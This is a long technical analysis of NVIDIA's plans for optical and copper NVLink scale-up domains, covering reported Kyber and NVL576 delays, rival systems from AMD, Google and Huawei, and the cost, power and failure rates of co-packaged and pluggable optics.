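NVIDIA's statements about the Feynman system conflict. The company wrote of optical links "for rack-to-rack scale-up", which suggests copper inside each rack. In his keynote, Huang promised a copper Kyber and a Kyber with co-packaged optics (CPO). He later told financial analysts that NVL1152 would be "all CPO", according to Patel and colleagues. The two Kyber versions may be the single rack and the eight-rack system, but it would still be unclear how the GPUs in the larger system connect to their first switch.

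Patel and colleagues report that the working plan is copper for that first link. They see a case for putting optics next to the GPU instead, because NVIDIA has not managed to double the speed of an electrical lane again, and without faster lanes each Feynman GPU will have unimpressive bandwidth. But they judge that manufacturing difficulty, cost and reliability rule out such optics for this generation. They also warn that a product so many years away is "highly likely to shift".

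How much the rack still limits the design depends on whether GPUs connect to the first switch by copper or by light. Copper can reach only about 144 GPUs, so any larger domain needs a second tier of switches. If the GPUs sent light directly, the first tier could span many racks, and switches with enough ports could connect several hundred GPUs in that single tier.

NVIDIA is working on parts that might eventually serve this purpose. In October 2026 one of its researchers, Nikola Nedovic, presented a prototype called optics-on-interposer at SEMICON West, a chip-industry conference. An interposer is a slab of silicon under a processor that connects it to its memory through very fine, short wires. Today's co-packaged optics sit beside the interposer, on the base of the package, where the wiring is coarser. The prototype moves them onto the interposer. According to Rojas (2026), in *Nvidia unveils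 optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers*, this fits more bandwidth into the same space and uses less power. The work is still research, and NVIDIA has announced no product or date. Rojas, drawing on the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, describes it as preparation for the years after 2028, too late for the first Feynman systems.

### The reported delays

On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis contradicted much of the 2027 roadmap in a series of posts on X. It wrote that the Kyber NVL144 had slipped by more than twelve months, to 2028, and that NVIDIA had cancelled the substitute, the NVL72x2, which would have matched Kyber's 144 GPUs by joining two back-to-back Oberon racks with copper. It also expected NVL576 to slip or ship only in small volumes. SemiAnalysis concluded that NVIDIA would have "no proven solution" for a larger Rubin Ultra domain in 2027 and would sell more Oberon racks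 instead (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026).

These setbacks have different causes. Kyber's reported problem is with a copper circuit board and doesn't involve optics. The board, called a midplane, stands between the GPU trays at the front of the rack and the switch trays at the back, and carries every link between the rack's 144 GPUs. Tom's Hardware cites trade analyses that describe 78 layers, pressed together from three stacks of 26, over an area of nearly a square metre. The wires on it are no more than 25 micrometres apart. A version with cables would need more than 20,000 of them. Patel and colleagues found that NVIDIA's prototype still uses some short cables, because its switch chips sit too far from the midplane for ordinary circuit-board wiring.

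NVL576 does not use the midplane, since its eight racks are ordinary Oberons. Its problem is the optics. SemiAnalysis does not expect an NVLink switch with co-packaged optics to be ready for full production before the Feynman generation. Some coverage confused the two problems. The Tom's Hardware article, for example, opens by describing the Kyber board as the part that joins eight Oberon racks. The posts, quoted at greater length in 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, clearly attribute Kyber's delay to the board and NVL576's to co-packaged optics.

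Nvidia cancelled the NVL72x2 for a different reason. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* reports that cloud companies objected to its unusual shape and to the work of running it. Customers did not want to operate two cabinets as one unit, even with copper links and largely familiar technology, and an NVL576 would require them to operate eight. Optical links would let the racks stand in a normal row, but they would not make it easier to install, repair and schedule eight racks together.

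SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die version of Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version with about half the performance. A Kyber rack would then contain 288 compute dies, half of the 576 that NVIDIA advertised in 2025, even though the domain still has 144 GPUs.

NVIDIA replied to Tom's Hardware with one sentence, "Our roadmap is intact", and did not answer follow-up questions. Tom's Hardware noted that this could refer to the March roadmap or to a later revision. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports a more specific denial to Digitimes, in which NVIDIA rejected the reports of a delay to 2028 and said its product plans had not changed. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan told Digitimes the rumored delay was unlikely to alter NVIDIA's chip roadmap, but the chips could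 arrive on time without the Kyber rack.

NVIDIA repeated its position in November, when Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said with the quarterly results that "our roadmap is on track". The company also confirmed that the Rubin NVL72 had shipped. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) gives the plan as Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. These dates are for GPU generations, and NVIDIA could meet both with 72-GPU copper racks alone, so they do not commit it to delivering NVL576 or NVL1152 in those years.

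It is unclear who is right about Kyber. SemiAnalysis named a particular part and a particular fault but did not identify its sources, and NVIDIA has flatly denied the delay. The two disagree less about NVL576 than the headlines suggested. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had already written in March that NVIDIA would make only test quantities, and NVIDIA has never published a volume target. NVIDIA's record is another reason for caution, since it announced optical domains of 256 GPUs in 2022 and 2023 and sold few, if any.

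A Kyber delay would also affect optical domains, because the NVL1152 consists of eight Kyber racks. If the midplane is not ready until 2028, NVIDIA will have to bring a new rack, a new GPU and a new kind of optical switch into production at about the same time. NVIDIA could reduce the risk by joining Oberon racks instead, and Tom's Hardware's March report includes a 576-GPU Feynman system of that kind. Optical NVLink domains will probably reach ordinary customers in 2028 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2029.

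### AMD, Broadcom and the open standards

SemiAnalysis argued that the gap in 2027 gives an opening to AMD's MI500X and to Google's TPU 8i, whose pods already join 1,152 chips. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, said in January 2026 that it would launch the MI500 series in 2027. AMD designed the previous generation for Helios, a rack with 72 GPUs, the same number as an NVL72.

A larger MI500 system may not need optics. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that AMD was planning a domain of 256 GPUs in three racks, with the switches in the middle rack and 128 GPUs on each side. In that layout, no GPU is more than one rack away from its switches, which is roughly the distance that powered copper cables can cover. The number comes from SemiAnalysis, not AMD, so it is weaker evidence than the launch date. If the number is right, AMD could have the larger domain in 2027 without showing whether optical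 links can extend a domain beyond one rack.

Broadcom's view is useful because it sells both electrical links and co-packaged optics. It also makes switch chips and helps Google design TPUs. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in December 2025 that engineers would keep scale-up links on copper for as long as they could, then turn to pluggable optics. They would adopt silicon photonics, the technology behind co-packaged optics, only when pluggable optics no longer worked well. He expected the switch to silicon photonics to happen eventually, but not soon. NVIDIA, by contrast, appears to plan to skip pluggable transceivers after trying them in Polyphe.

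The open standards would permit domains about as large as NVIDIA's. UALink, the scale-up standard that AMD supports, and Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE), Broadcom's specification for scale-up over Ethernet, each allow up to 1,024 accelerators, 128 fewer than NVL1152 would have. UALink also excludes links between switches, so a UALink domain of 576 accelerators could not use NVL576's two-tier layout and would have to connect every accelerator directly to every switch.

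Connecting 1,024 accelerators in one tier requires switch chips with 1,024 ports each, or 204.8 Tb/s if every port runs at 200 Gb/s. Spectrum-6, NVIDIA's newest Ethernet switch, handles 102.4 Tb/s over 512 lanes. With chips of that capacity, a single tier can connect only 512 accelerators unless each port runs at half speed. At 72 to a rack, 512 accelerators fill more than seven racks, too many for copper cables to reach across. Following the UALink Consortium's advice to use ordinary Ethernet beyond four racks would limit a domain to 288 accelerators. The specification allows up to 1,024, but actual systems may be much smaller.

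### The case for copper where possible

The rule among engineers who prefer copper, as The Next Platform puts it, is "Copper when you can, optics when you must", and it is "an economic rule as much as a technical one". Cray supercomputers followed it decades ago, with copper backplanes inside the rack and optical links between racks, and the NVL576 design follows it too.

One argument is that a builder can move the chips closer together instead of making the links longer. NVIDIA's new Vera rack, for example, packs 256 CPUs into one cabinet so that copper links can reach them all, though CPUs packed this densely need liquid cooling. Patel and colleagues say the money saved on optical transceivers more than pays for the cooling. The NVL72 and Kyber racks pack GPUs closely for the same reason.

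Copper links have also gained bandwidth, even as their reach has fallen. A Rubin GPU has 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, twice as much as the Blackwell generation. Yet NVIDIA counts about 5,000 copper cables in the Rubin rack, close to the number of wire pairs in the older NVL72. Bandwidth doubled because each pair now carries data in both directions at once, which required neither faster signals nor a thicker bundle. This method can double bandwidth only once, so the next doubling will require a different one.

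A rack that customers already know also has an advantage. Rubin reuses the Oberon design, and Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. NVIDIA can sell such a rack as fast as its suppliers can build it. A customer who buys an eight-rack domain has more to learn, faces more possible failures, and benefits only if the software uses the extra GPUs well.

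The rule is less useful once a rack is full. Patel and colleagues, who share NVIDIA's preference for copper inside the rack, write that NVIDIA is close to the greatest density copper allows, and that a domain of more than 144 GPUs across several racks needs optics. If the reports about Kyber's midplane are accurate, even 144 is proving difficult. The rule also depends on prices, which depend partly on how many optical parts companies buy. The Next Platform argues that NVIDIA is large enough that its orders alone could bring co-packaged optics into mass production and make them cheaper for everyone. NVIDIA would have to place those orders while copper was still cheaper for most of its customers.

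## Do cost and power rule out optical scale-up?

Cost and power rule out running NVLink at full speed through pluggable transceivers, the most obvious design, but they are less of an obstacle to other designs. Sending less data between racks reduces cost and power in proportion, and co-packaged optics need about a third of the power of pluggable transceivers for the same bandwidth. Google avoids most of the expense by using a topology with few optical links.

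### The bill for replacing an NVL72's copper

Each GPU in an NVL72 can send 7.2 Tb/s and receive 7.2 Tb/s. A common type of pluggable transceiver carries 800 Gb/s each way, so each GPU would need nine, with nine more at the switch ends of the fibres. The 72 GPUs would therefore need 1,296 transceivers in total.

Such a module uses 16 to 17 watts according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), which also cites a figure of about 15 watts from Meta. At 15 watts each, 1,296 modules use 19.4 kilowatts. Jensen Huang gave nearly the same number when he presented the NVL72 in March 2024, saying that optics would have taken 20 kilowatts "just to drive the NVLink spine" (quoted in Patel and Nishball, 2024, *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*). The rack draws about 124 kilowatts, so optics would have raised its power use by nearly a sixth.

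Copper links use some power, although Huang added that copper did the job "completely for free". The circuits that drive signals down the wires use about 5 kilowatts per rack, based on Lightmatter's figure for copper's energy per bit. A rack with pluggable transceivers would need those circuits too, so the 20 kilowatts would be additional.

Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, priced the same change at $550,800 per rack, using 648 modules of 1.6 Tb/s at about $850 each. If NVIDIA kept its 75% gross margin, it would charge four times that, or $2.2 million. Amir, Krebs and colleagues (2026), in *ACOS*, a Technion study of cheap optical switches, list public prices of $650 to $850 for 800 Gb/s modules that reach 100 to 500 metres. At those prices, modules with the same total bandwidth would cost $840,000 to $1.1 million per rack.

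According to SemiAnalysis's 2026 figures for clusters of GB300 racks, networking makes up 15% of the cost of a cluster with three layers of scale-out switches. Transceiver modules make up 60% of that, or 9% of the cluster's cost. Each GPU's 800 Gb/s connection needs one link's worth of capacity at each of the three layers, with a module at each end of the link, so the 9% pays for about six modules per GPU. Each additional module per GPU therefore adds about 1.5% to the cluster's cost. The 1.5% figure is slightly too high because some of the 9% pays for modules in other networks.

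Replacing the copper in an NVL72 with optics would take 18 modules per GPU and add about 27% to the cost of the cluster. It would also add 270 watts per GPU, a 12% increase over the roughly 2,200 watts per GPU that such a cluster draws. The domain would still have only 72 GPUs, which copper already connects, so the expense makes sense only if the optics join more racks.

### Pluggable optics in an NVL576

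In 2024 Patel and colleagues worked out what a 576-GPU Blackwell domain with pluggable transceivers would cost. Copper would connect the GPUs to 288 switch chips in the compute racks, and fibre would connect those chips to 144 more in a second layer. At full bandwidth, the fibre links would again need the equivalent of eighteen 800 Gb/s modules per GPU. The additional parts would cost NVIDIA over $5.6 million, or $9,700 per GPU. The modules would make up about $4.4 million of that, at $850 for each 1.6 Tb/s unit. If NVIDIA charged a 75% margin, customers would pay an extra $38,800 per GPU.

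They called the design "basically untenable" even if NVIDIA took no profit on these parts. But they did not weigh the price against the extra work a larger domain could do. By the estimate above, the modules would add about 27% to the cost of a cluster, so the cluster would have to do at least that much more work to justify them. Whether training speeds up that much depends on the model and on how engineers divide it among the chips.

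Optical links would cost more and use more power with Rubin Ultra, because each GPU sends twice as much data. At 14.4 Tb/s each way, 576 GPUs would fill 5,184 links of 1.6 Tb/s, which need 10,368 modules, one at each end. At 30 watts each, the modules would use 311 kilowatts. Patel and colleagues (2026) assume that a generic 1.6 Tb/s module costs $1,000, which brings the total to $10.4 million, or $18,000 per GPU. That is over half the per-GPU cost of a GB300 cluster, though the share would be smaller for Rubin Ultra if its GPUs cost more.

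NVIDIA could avoid most of this expense by giving the network less bandwidth between racks than within them. With a quarter of the bandwidth, the second tier would need 2,592 modules, which would cost $2.6 million and use 78 kilowatts. The full-speed design needs 864 switch chips, and the reduced-bandwidth design could use about half as many.

The drawback is that GPUs would no longer be equally well connected. Each could still send 14.4 Tb/s within its rack, but only 3.6 Tb/s, or 450 GB/s, to the other seven racks. If a GPU spread its data evenly over the domain, seven-eighths of the data would leave the rack, and the links between racks would limit the GPU to less than 30% of its full rate. Software would therefore have to account for which GPUs share a rack.

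Even so, 450 GB/s is 4.5 times what an 800 Gb/s scale-out port provides. It is also about twice the upper end of the 117 to 235 GB/s that Xu and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic. Rubin Ultra would have a smaller margin than this suggests, because faster GPUs finish their calculations sooner and leave less time to move the data. Still, a quarter of the bandwidth looks like a reasonable compromise.

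### Where co-packaged optics save energy

A pluggable transceiver is typically 15 to 30 centimetres from the switch or accelerator chip. The electrical signal deteriorates on the way, so most transceivers contain a digital signal processor (DSP) that cleans it up before the transceiver converts it to light. Patel and colleagues estimate that the DSP accounts for about half the power used by an 800 Gb/s transceiver and 20% to 30% of the cost of its parts.

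The path from the chip to co-packaged optics is much shorter, so the signal stays clean enough to need no DSP and the chip can drive it with simpler, lower-power circuits.

Engineers compare links by the energy they use per bit, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A link that uses one picojoule per bit draws one watt at 1 Tb/s. The table gives Lightmatter's figures in these units, from *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*.

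| Type of link | Optical converter | Chip's own circuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | None | 5 | 5 |
| Pluggable transceiver with DSP | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Pluggable transceiver without DSP | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Co-packaged optics | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Lightmatter's stacked optics | 2.3 | 2 | 4.3 |

Lightmatter sells the product in the last row, but other sources support its figures for the converters. Meta reported that the optics in a co-packaged switch from Broadcom use 5.4 watts per 800 Gb/s, or about 7 picojoules per bit. It reported 15 watts for a pluggable transceiver, or about 19 picojoules per bit, which is a little more than Lightmatter's figure.

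The figure of 5 picojoules for the chip's own circuits in a co-packaged link is more doubtful, because Lightmatter assumes the same long-distance circuits that a pluggable transceiver needs, although a shorter path should allow simpler ones. The total for co-packaged optics is therefore probably below 12 picojoules, but copper still uses less energy wherever it can reach.

Co-packaged parts may also be cheaper. Patel and colleagues compare two versions of an NVIDIA scale-out switch with 115.2 Tb/s of bandwidth. The pluggable transceivers cost $72,000, whereas the co-packaged converters and lasers cost $35,000 to $40,000. But if the switch vendor adds a 60% gross margin, the customer pays $80,000 to $90,000 for the co-packaged parts, which is more than the transceivers cost on the open market. The comparison favors co-packaged optics more in an NVLink domain, because NVIDIA would probably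 add a margin to pluggable transceivers as well.

At full speed, the second tier of a Rubin Ultra NVL576 needs as much optical bandwidth as 144 of these switches. The next table applies the same prices to that tier, along with a power draw of 5 watts per 800 Gb/s for co-packaged optics. It leaves out vendors' margins and the additional switch chips.

| Bandwidth between racks | Pluggable, per GPU | Co-packaged, per GPU |
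|---|---|---|
| Full | $18,000 and 540 W | $8,800–10,000 and 180 W |
| One quarter | $4,500 and 135 W | $2,200–2,500 and 45 W |

Reducing the network's bandwidth saves more than changing the type of optics. Doing both cuts the cost to about an eighth of the full-speed pluggable design's and makes the power draw small compared with the machine's total of over two kilowatts per GPU.

### Why co-packaged optics are not yet cheap

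These prices assume that factories can make the parts in quantity, and so far they have made few. Patel and colleagues report that putting the converters into the package costs more than the converters themselves. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X switch package has 36 converters, including four spares, soldered to a base 110 millimetres square. If 99% of attachments succeeded, only 70% of packages would have all 36 working, but nearly all would have the 32 they need. Each optical fibre also has to line up with a channel on the chip to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Workers still do part of this alignment by hand, and each added fibre lowers the yield.

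Lasers are another bottleneck. Most designs keep them in a separate, replaceable module, away from the chip's heat. But light is lost at every connection between the module and the chip, so each laser has to emit about 280 milliwatts, and high-power lasers run hot and age faster. NVIDIA's 115.2 Tb/s switch uses 18 laser modules. At the same ratio, the second tier of one NVL576 would need 2,592 modules at full bandwidth, or 648 at a quarter of that bandwidth.

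Current production is small by comparison. In January 2026 Patel and colleagues expected NVIDIA to ship 10,000 to 15,000 co-packaged scale-out switches during the year. If each had 115.2 Tb/s of bandwidth, their optics would supply only 70 to 100 full-speed NVL576 domains, or 40,000 to 60,000 GPUs. The news site Coinlive later relayed a SemiAnalysis forecast that mass production could slip to 2028 or 2029 because of yield, cost and difficulty integrating the optics with the chips.

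Customers have their own reasons to wait. To replace a broken fibre connector in a co-packaged switch, a technician has to open the case and thread the new one through without disturbing its neighbours. If a converter fails, the customer may have to replace the whole switch, so the failure rate matters a great deal. Customers can make transceiver makers compete for their business, but they would have to buy co-packaged optics from the few companies that make the switches.

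Scale-out networks also give customers little reason to risk adopting co-packaged optics. Patel and colleagues calculate that using co-packaged optics in a three-layer scale-out network would lower a cluster's total cost by 3% and its power use by 2%. Scale-up links carry about nine times as much data per GPU, so the savings there are much larger. But the industry is trying to gain experience with the technology on scale-out switches first.

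### Other ways to carry the data

Several technologies offer some of the benefits of co-packaged optics with less risk, including a denser pluggable module called XPO. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026) describes a liquid-cooled design, backed by a group of over 150 companies, with up to four times the bandwidth of today's modules in the same front-panel space. Space is a serious constraint. A panel one rack unit high holds 32 modules of 1.6 Tb/s, so the 10,368 modules of a full-speed NVL576 would fill 324 units, or seven to eight racks. XPO could reduce that to 81 units, and technicians could still swap the modules. But signals would still have to cross the circuit board to the front panel, so XPO does not offer the main energy saving of co-packaged optics.

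Near-packaged optics, which Huawei has chosen for the Atlas 960E, are easier to repair than co-packaged ones because a technician can often detach the converter from its socket. Patel and colleagues report that Lightmatter plans to sell near-packaged parts first, partly because customers can use the same accelerator with either copper or optics. Coinlive reported that SemiAnalysis expected some near-packaged projects to speed up even as co-packaged optics were delayed.

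In Lightmatter's table, removing the DSP from an ordinary pluggable module saves nearly as much energy as co-packaging. Without the DSP, the accelerator or switch must send a signal clean enough to still be usable at the front panel, so engineers have to design the module and the machine together. Pluggable modules without a DSP have been available for years but are not widely used.

Another approach is to use many slow channels in place of a few fast ones. NVIDIA has considered doing this with arrays of small, cheap lasers called VCSELs, though Patel and colleagues do not think they are an immediate priority. MicroLED links would use tiny light-emitting diodes instead, which would avoid the shortage of high-power lasers.

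Copper is improving too. In co-packaged copper, the cables start on the chip's package and bypass the lossy circuit board. Patel and colleagues think this could allow lane speed to double again, with far fewer manufacturing problems than co-packaged optics. It would help copper remain in use inside the rack, but the cables would not reach across a row of eight racks.

### How Google and Huawei afford it

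Google's domains are much larger than an NVL576 and use far less optical hardware per chip. A TPU v4 cube has 96 optical connections for its 64 chips, so each chip needs an average of 1.5 converters. Google's engineers reported in 2023 that the optical switches and other optical parts made up less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

The type of switch accounts for part of the saving. A packet switch converts light into electricity and back, so every port needs a transceiver. At the prices that Amir and colleagues list, an 800 Gb/s port costs about $470 and its transceiver another $850. An optical circuit switch needs no transceivers, and a large switch costs about $520 per pair of fibres, however fast the links are. But this advantage disappears if each link uses many fibres. With eight pairs per link, the optical switch would cost about $4,200 per link, three times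 as much as the packet switch port and its transceiver. Google uses fewer fibres by sending light both ways along each one.

Amir and colleagues propose to lower the cost further with thousands of tiny optical switches, at $22 to $70 each, that rearrange the network several times within each training step. They estimate that such a network would cost 27% less than a packet-switched one for 4,096 GPUs and 19% less for 32,768. Nobody has built a network of this kind, but in their simulations it performed about as well as the packet-switched one for most models. It slowed one mixture-of-experts model considerably, because tokens had to pass through several chips to reach their experts.

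Google saves mostly by providing less bandwidth across the domain. Suppose that TPU 8t keeps the layout of TPU v4, with 1.5 optical connections per chip, and that each connection runs at 1.6 Tb/s over one pair of fibres. At the prices above, the converters and switch ports would cost about $2,300 per chip, and the converters would use 45 watts per chip. That is almost the same as for an NVL576 with co-packaged optics and a quarter of the full bandwidth between racks. The TPU 8t pod connects nearly 17 times as many chips, but a chip that spreads its data over the whole pod can send at most 67 GB/s, whereas each GPU in the NVL576 could send 450 GB/s to other racks.

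Google does this without co-packaged optics. Patel and colleagues describe it as the most hesitant of the large cloud companies to adopt them, because it puts reliability ahead of maximum performance.

Huawei instead accepts higher power consumption in its CloudMatrix384, which uses pluggable transceivers. Lightmatter cites it as a case where power matters less than the size of the domain. The larger Atlas 960E would need about 12 pluggable transceivers per accelerator, which at 15 watts each would use 740 kilowatts across the system. That probably helps explain why Huawei moved to near-packaged optics for it.

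Huawei's sales of the older SuperPoD suggest that customers can afford pluggable optics in a switched domain of 384 chips. They are weaker evidence that optics can compete with copper on price, because export controls have kept many of Huawei's customers from buying an NVL72.

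## Would laser and link failures undermine a larger domain?

Links would fail often in a large optical domain, but that need not undermine it. At the failure rates that Google and Meta have reported, a 576-GPU NVLink domain with full bandwidth between its racks would lose an optical link every few days. The effect on training depends on whether each failure stops the job. Google's TPU pods can work around most faults, although Google's customers can count on only about nine-tenths of a pod for their largest jobs. NVIDIA has not yet shown that an optical NVLink domain can work around most faults too.

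### How an optical link fails

A passive copper cable is just wire and connectors. An optical link also has a laser, a modulator that imprints data on the light, a detector and control electronics, any of which can fail. Patel and colleagues write that the laser is often the most common point of failure. Connectors are another weak point because light passes between fibres through a spot much narrower than a hair, which a speck of dust can block.

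Google's experience suggests that manufacturers can largely prevent laser failures. Ryohei Urata of Google told an industry summit in October 2025 that the company had eliminated them in the optical systems of its sixth-generation TPUs, according to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025). He said dozens of smaller causes of failure remained, including firmware bugs, faulty wire bonds and poor circuit boards.

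A link flap is a temporary fault in which the connection drops and soon returns, for instance because a dust particle drifted through the light path inside a pluggable transceiver. Nothing needs replacing, but the interruption can still stop a training job. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said at the same summit that interruptions matter more than broken components. Converge Digest reports that he also blamed firmware, control logic and brief link resets.

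### How often would a link fail?

Engineers express failure rates in FIT, short for "failures in time", which is the expected number of failures per billion device-hours. A device rated at 100 FIT fails on average once in ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years. A large domain has so many devices, however, that failures are still frequent:

hours between failures = 1,000,000,000 ÷ (number of devices × FIT)

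With Rubin Ultra GPUs and full bandwidth between racks, an NVL576 would need 10,368 transceiver modules, two for each link. If each module had a failure rate of 100 FIT (failures per billion hours of operation), one would fail about every 40 days, or every four days at 1,000 FIT.

Published failure rates are closer to 1,000 FIT for each end of a link. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of operating TPU v4 pods at Google. On an average day, 0.005% of the cables between chips failed, which is equivalent to 2,080 FIT. That figure covers both copper and optical cables, so the rate for optical cables alone may have been higher. Urata gave a rate of 0.004% a day for optical links, or about 1,670 FIT. Both rates are per link, so each end accounts for roughly 800 to 1,000 FIT.

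Patel and colleagues report Meta's figures as one failure per 0.5 to 1 million hours for pluggable transceivers and one per 2.6 million hours for co-packaged optics. The table applies all these rates to the full-speed NVL576.

| Source of the rate | Type of link | FIT | Time between failures in an NVL576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zu and colleagues | TPU v4 cables, copper and optical | 2,080 per link | 3.9 days |
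| Urata, Google | TPU optical links | 1,670 per link | 4.8 days |
| Meta | Pluggable transceivers | 1,000–2,000 per device | 2–4 days |
| Meta | Co-packaged optics | 385 per device | 10 days |

The intervals based on Meta's figures may be too long, because Meta counted hours for 400 Gb/s ports, whereas the NVL576 modules would run at 1.6 Tb/s and have more lanes that can fail. But a domain with a quarter of the bandwidth between racks would have a quarter as many links, so all the intervals would be four times as long.

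Parts other than the optics also fail. Zu and colleagues report that 0.08% of TPU machines, which have four chips each, failed on an average day. At that rate, 144 machines, or 576 chips, would have a failure about every nine days. Together, the links in a full-speed NVL576 would therefore fail about twice as often as the machines, or about half as often if the links had a quarter of the bandwidth. The machine failure rate is for TPUs, and GPU servers may be more or less reliable.

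In a TPU v4 pod, which has only 1.5 optical connections per chip, machine failures outnumber optical ones by almost three to one. Yet Converge Digest reports that optics are the number one failure point in Google's infrastructure. Both may be true, since a machine contains many kinds of parts and optics could still cause more failures than any one of them.

### Does copper fail a hundred times less often?

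A common claim, probably originating at Microsoft, is that optical links fail up to 100 times as often as copper. Microsoft's article *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* gives this figure but not the number of links or hours behind it. The article promotes a rival technology, the microLED link that Benyahya, Gomez Diaz and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *Mosaic* (2025). Xu and colleagues repeat the claim for active optical cables, which have a transceiver permanently attached at each end, but they attribute it to earlier work and add no measurements.

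A large difference is plausible, because a passive cable has few parts that can fail. But "up to" 100 is an upper limit, and Microsoft has an interest in a high number. If an optical link fails at 2,000 FIT and copper is 100 times more reliable, a copper link would fail at 20 FIT. At that rate, an NVL72 rack, whose copper carries as much data as 648 links of 800 Gb/s, would have a cable fault about once every nine years.

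That seems optimistic for such a dense bundle. The rack contains over 5,000 cables totalling 3.2 kilometres, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, and each cable has a connection at both ends. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) expect an NVL72 to fail more often than older eight-GPU servers, partly because it has more cables. Alduino said that Meta now has systems spanning two racks, and that even maintaining a copper backplane between them is a challenge. No failure rates for the copper in NVL72 racks seem to be public, so nobody outside the industry can check the hundredfold claim against the most relevant product.

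### What the tests of co-packaged optics found

The best public evidence on co-packaged optics comes from Meta, which tested 15 Broadcom switches in a high-temperature laboratory. Broadcom (2025) announced in October that the switches had run for one million port-hours without a link flap. This total counts each 400 Gb/s port separately, and each switch has 128 of them, so the 15 switches reached it in only about 22 days. Meta later extended the test to 15 million port-hours, or about 325 days.

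The longer test produced the average of 2.6 million hours between failures. Patel and colleagues compare it with 550,000 hours for one type of pluggable transceiver worldwide, so co-packaged optics appear almost five times as reliable. But 15 million hours at that rate implies only about six failures, so the true average could plausibly be from 1.1 to 7 million hours. The low end is hardly better than Meta's best figure for pluggable transceivers.

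Alduino said that none of the failures was unserviceable, meaning technicians could repair them all. Repairs may still take much longer than replacing a pluggable transceiver, which a technician can swap in seconds, as ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* points out. In the model Meta tested, an unserviceable failure would affect 64 ports of 800 Gb/s.

*VCSEL-based CPO* reports a rate of unserviceable failures below 66 FIT. This appears to be a ceiling inferred from a test with no such failures, since one failure in 15 million hours would be 67 FIT. But by the usual statistical rule, zero failures in 15 million hours only support a ceiling of 200 FIT at 95% confidence.

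Micas Networks, which makes a switch that uses the same Broadcom device, reported four million hours without a link flap, according to Converge Digest's *Micas Hits 4 Million Link Flap-Free Hours in Testing* (2025). Micas ran its trials with large cloud companies, so Meta's total may include some of the same hours.

Much more data should come from a network that the cloud company Lambda announced on 16 November 2026. It uses NVIDIA switches with co-packaged optics to connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec. If each GPU has one 800 Gb/s port, the network will accumulate 15 million hours, as Meta counts them, in about a month.

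Lambda's scale-out network uses switches to connect GB300 NVL72 racks to one another (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). Each scale-up domain still has 72 GPUs on copper. The deployment can therefore show whether co-packaged converters survive in a working data centre, but not how an NVLink domain behaves when a converter fails.

Lambda has also published little about failures so far. It claims "up to 15x higher reliability" in its press release, *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* (Photonics Online), but gives no failure counts or device-hours. It reports that the co-packaged optics ran at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for pluggable ones. Cooler parts generally last longer, so higher reliability is plausible, but the temperatures do not establish a factor of 15.

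### Why a failure costs more in a tightly coupled domain

A failure can waste training time by interrupting the job, which then has to reload its last saved state and repeat some work. It can also leave hardware idle until someone repairs it, which can take days.

Interruptions add up across a large job. A job with 18,432 GPUs would fill 32 domains of 576. If each domain lost a link every four days, a link would fail somewhere in the job every three hours. If each failure stopped the job for 15 minutes, the job would lose about 8% of its time, or about 3% with co-packaged optics at Meta's rate. In a scale-out network, traffic can usually take another route around a broken link, so the job continues. An optical scale-up domain would also need to be able to route traffic around broken links.

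A single failure idles more working hardware in a tightly coupled domain because the chips depend on each other's results. In tensor parallelism, each chip computes part of every layer, so if one chip fails, the whole group stops. The other chips running that copy of the model may then have to stop too.

Arfeen and colleagues calculated how this loss grows with group size. With 0.1% of GPUs out of service and groups of 64, only 94% of a 32,000-GPU cluster remains available. If 99.9% of GPUs work and failures are independent, the chance that all *g* GPUs in a group work is 0.999 to the power *g*, which gives nearly the same answer. The table extends the calculation to larger groups.

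| GPUs in the group | Groups with every GPU working |
|---|---|
| 8 | 99.2% |
| 64 | 93.8% |
| 144 | 86.6% |
| 576 | 56.2% |
| 1,152 | 31.6% |

It is realistic for 0.1% of GPUs to be out of service at once. Arfeen and colleagues simulated 15 days of failures, using the rates that Meta reported from training Llama 3 and assuming that hardware repairs take three to five days. For 81% of the simulated period, more than 0.1% of the GPUs were out of service. When they tripled the failure rate, the availability of 64-GPU groups fell to as low as 80%.

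These losses come from dead GPUs, so they would occur even if the optics were perfect. They also depend on the size of the group, not of the domain. Software could divide a 576-GPU domain into nine groups of 64, and a dead GPU would then stop only one group. But a larger domain is most useful when software spreads closely coupled work over more of its chips, and a dead GPU then stops more of them.

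### Keeping a damaged group at work

The simplest remedy is to drop any copy of the model that has a failed GPU, but this wastes many working GPUs. Arfeen and colleagues propose nonuniform tensor parallelism, which lets a group with failed GPUs continue with those that remain. If two GPUs in a group of 64 fail, the software divides each layer among the other 62.

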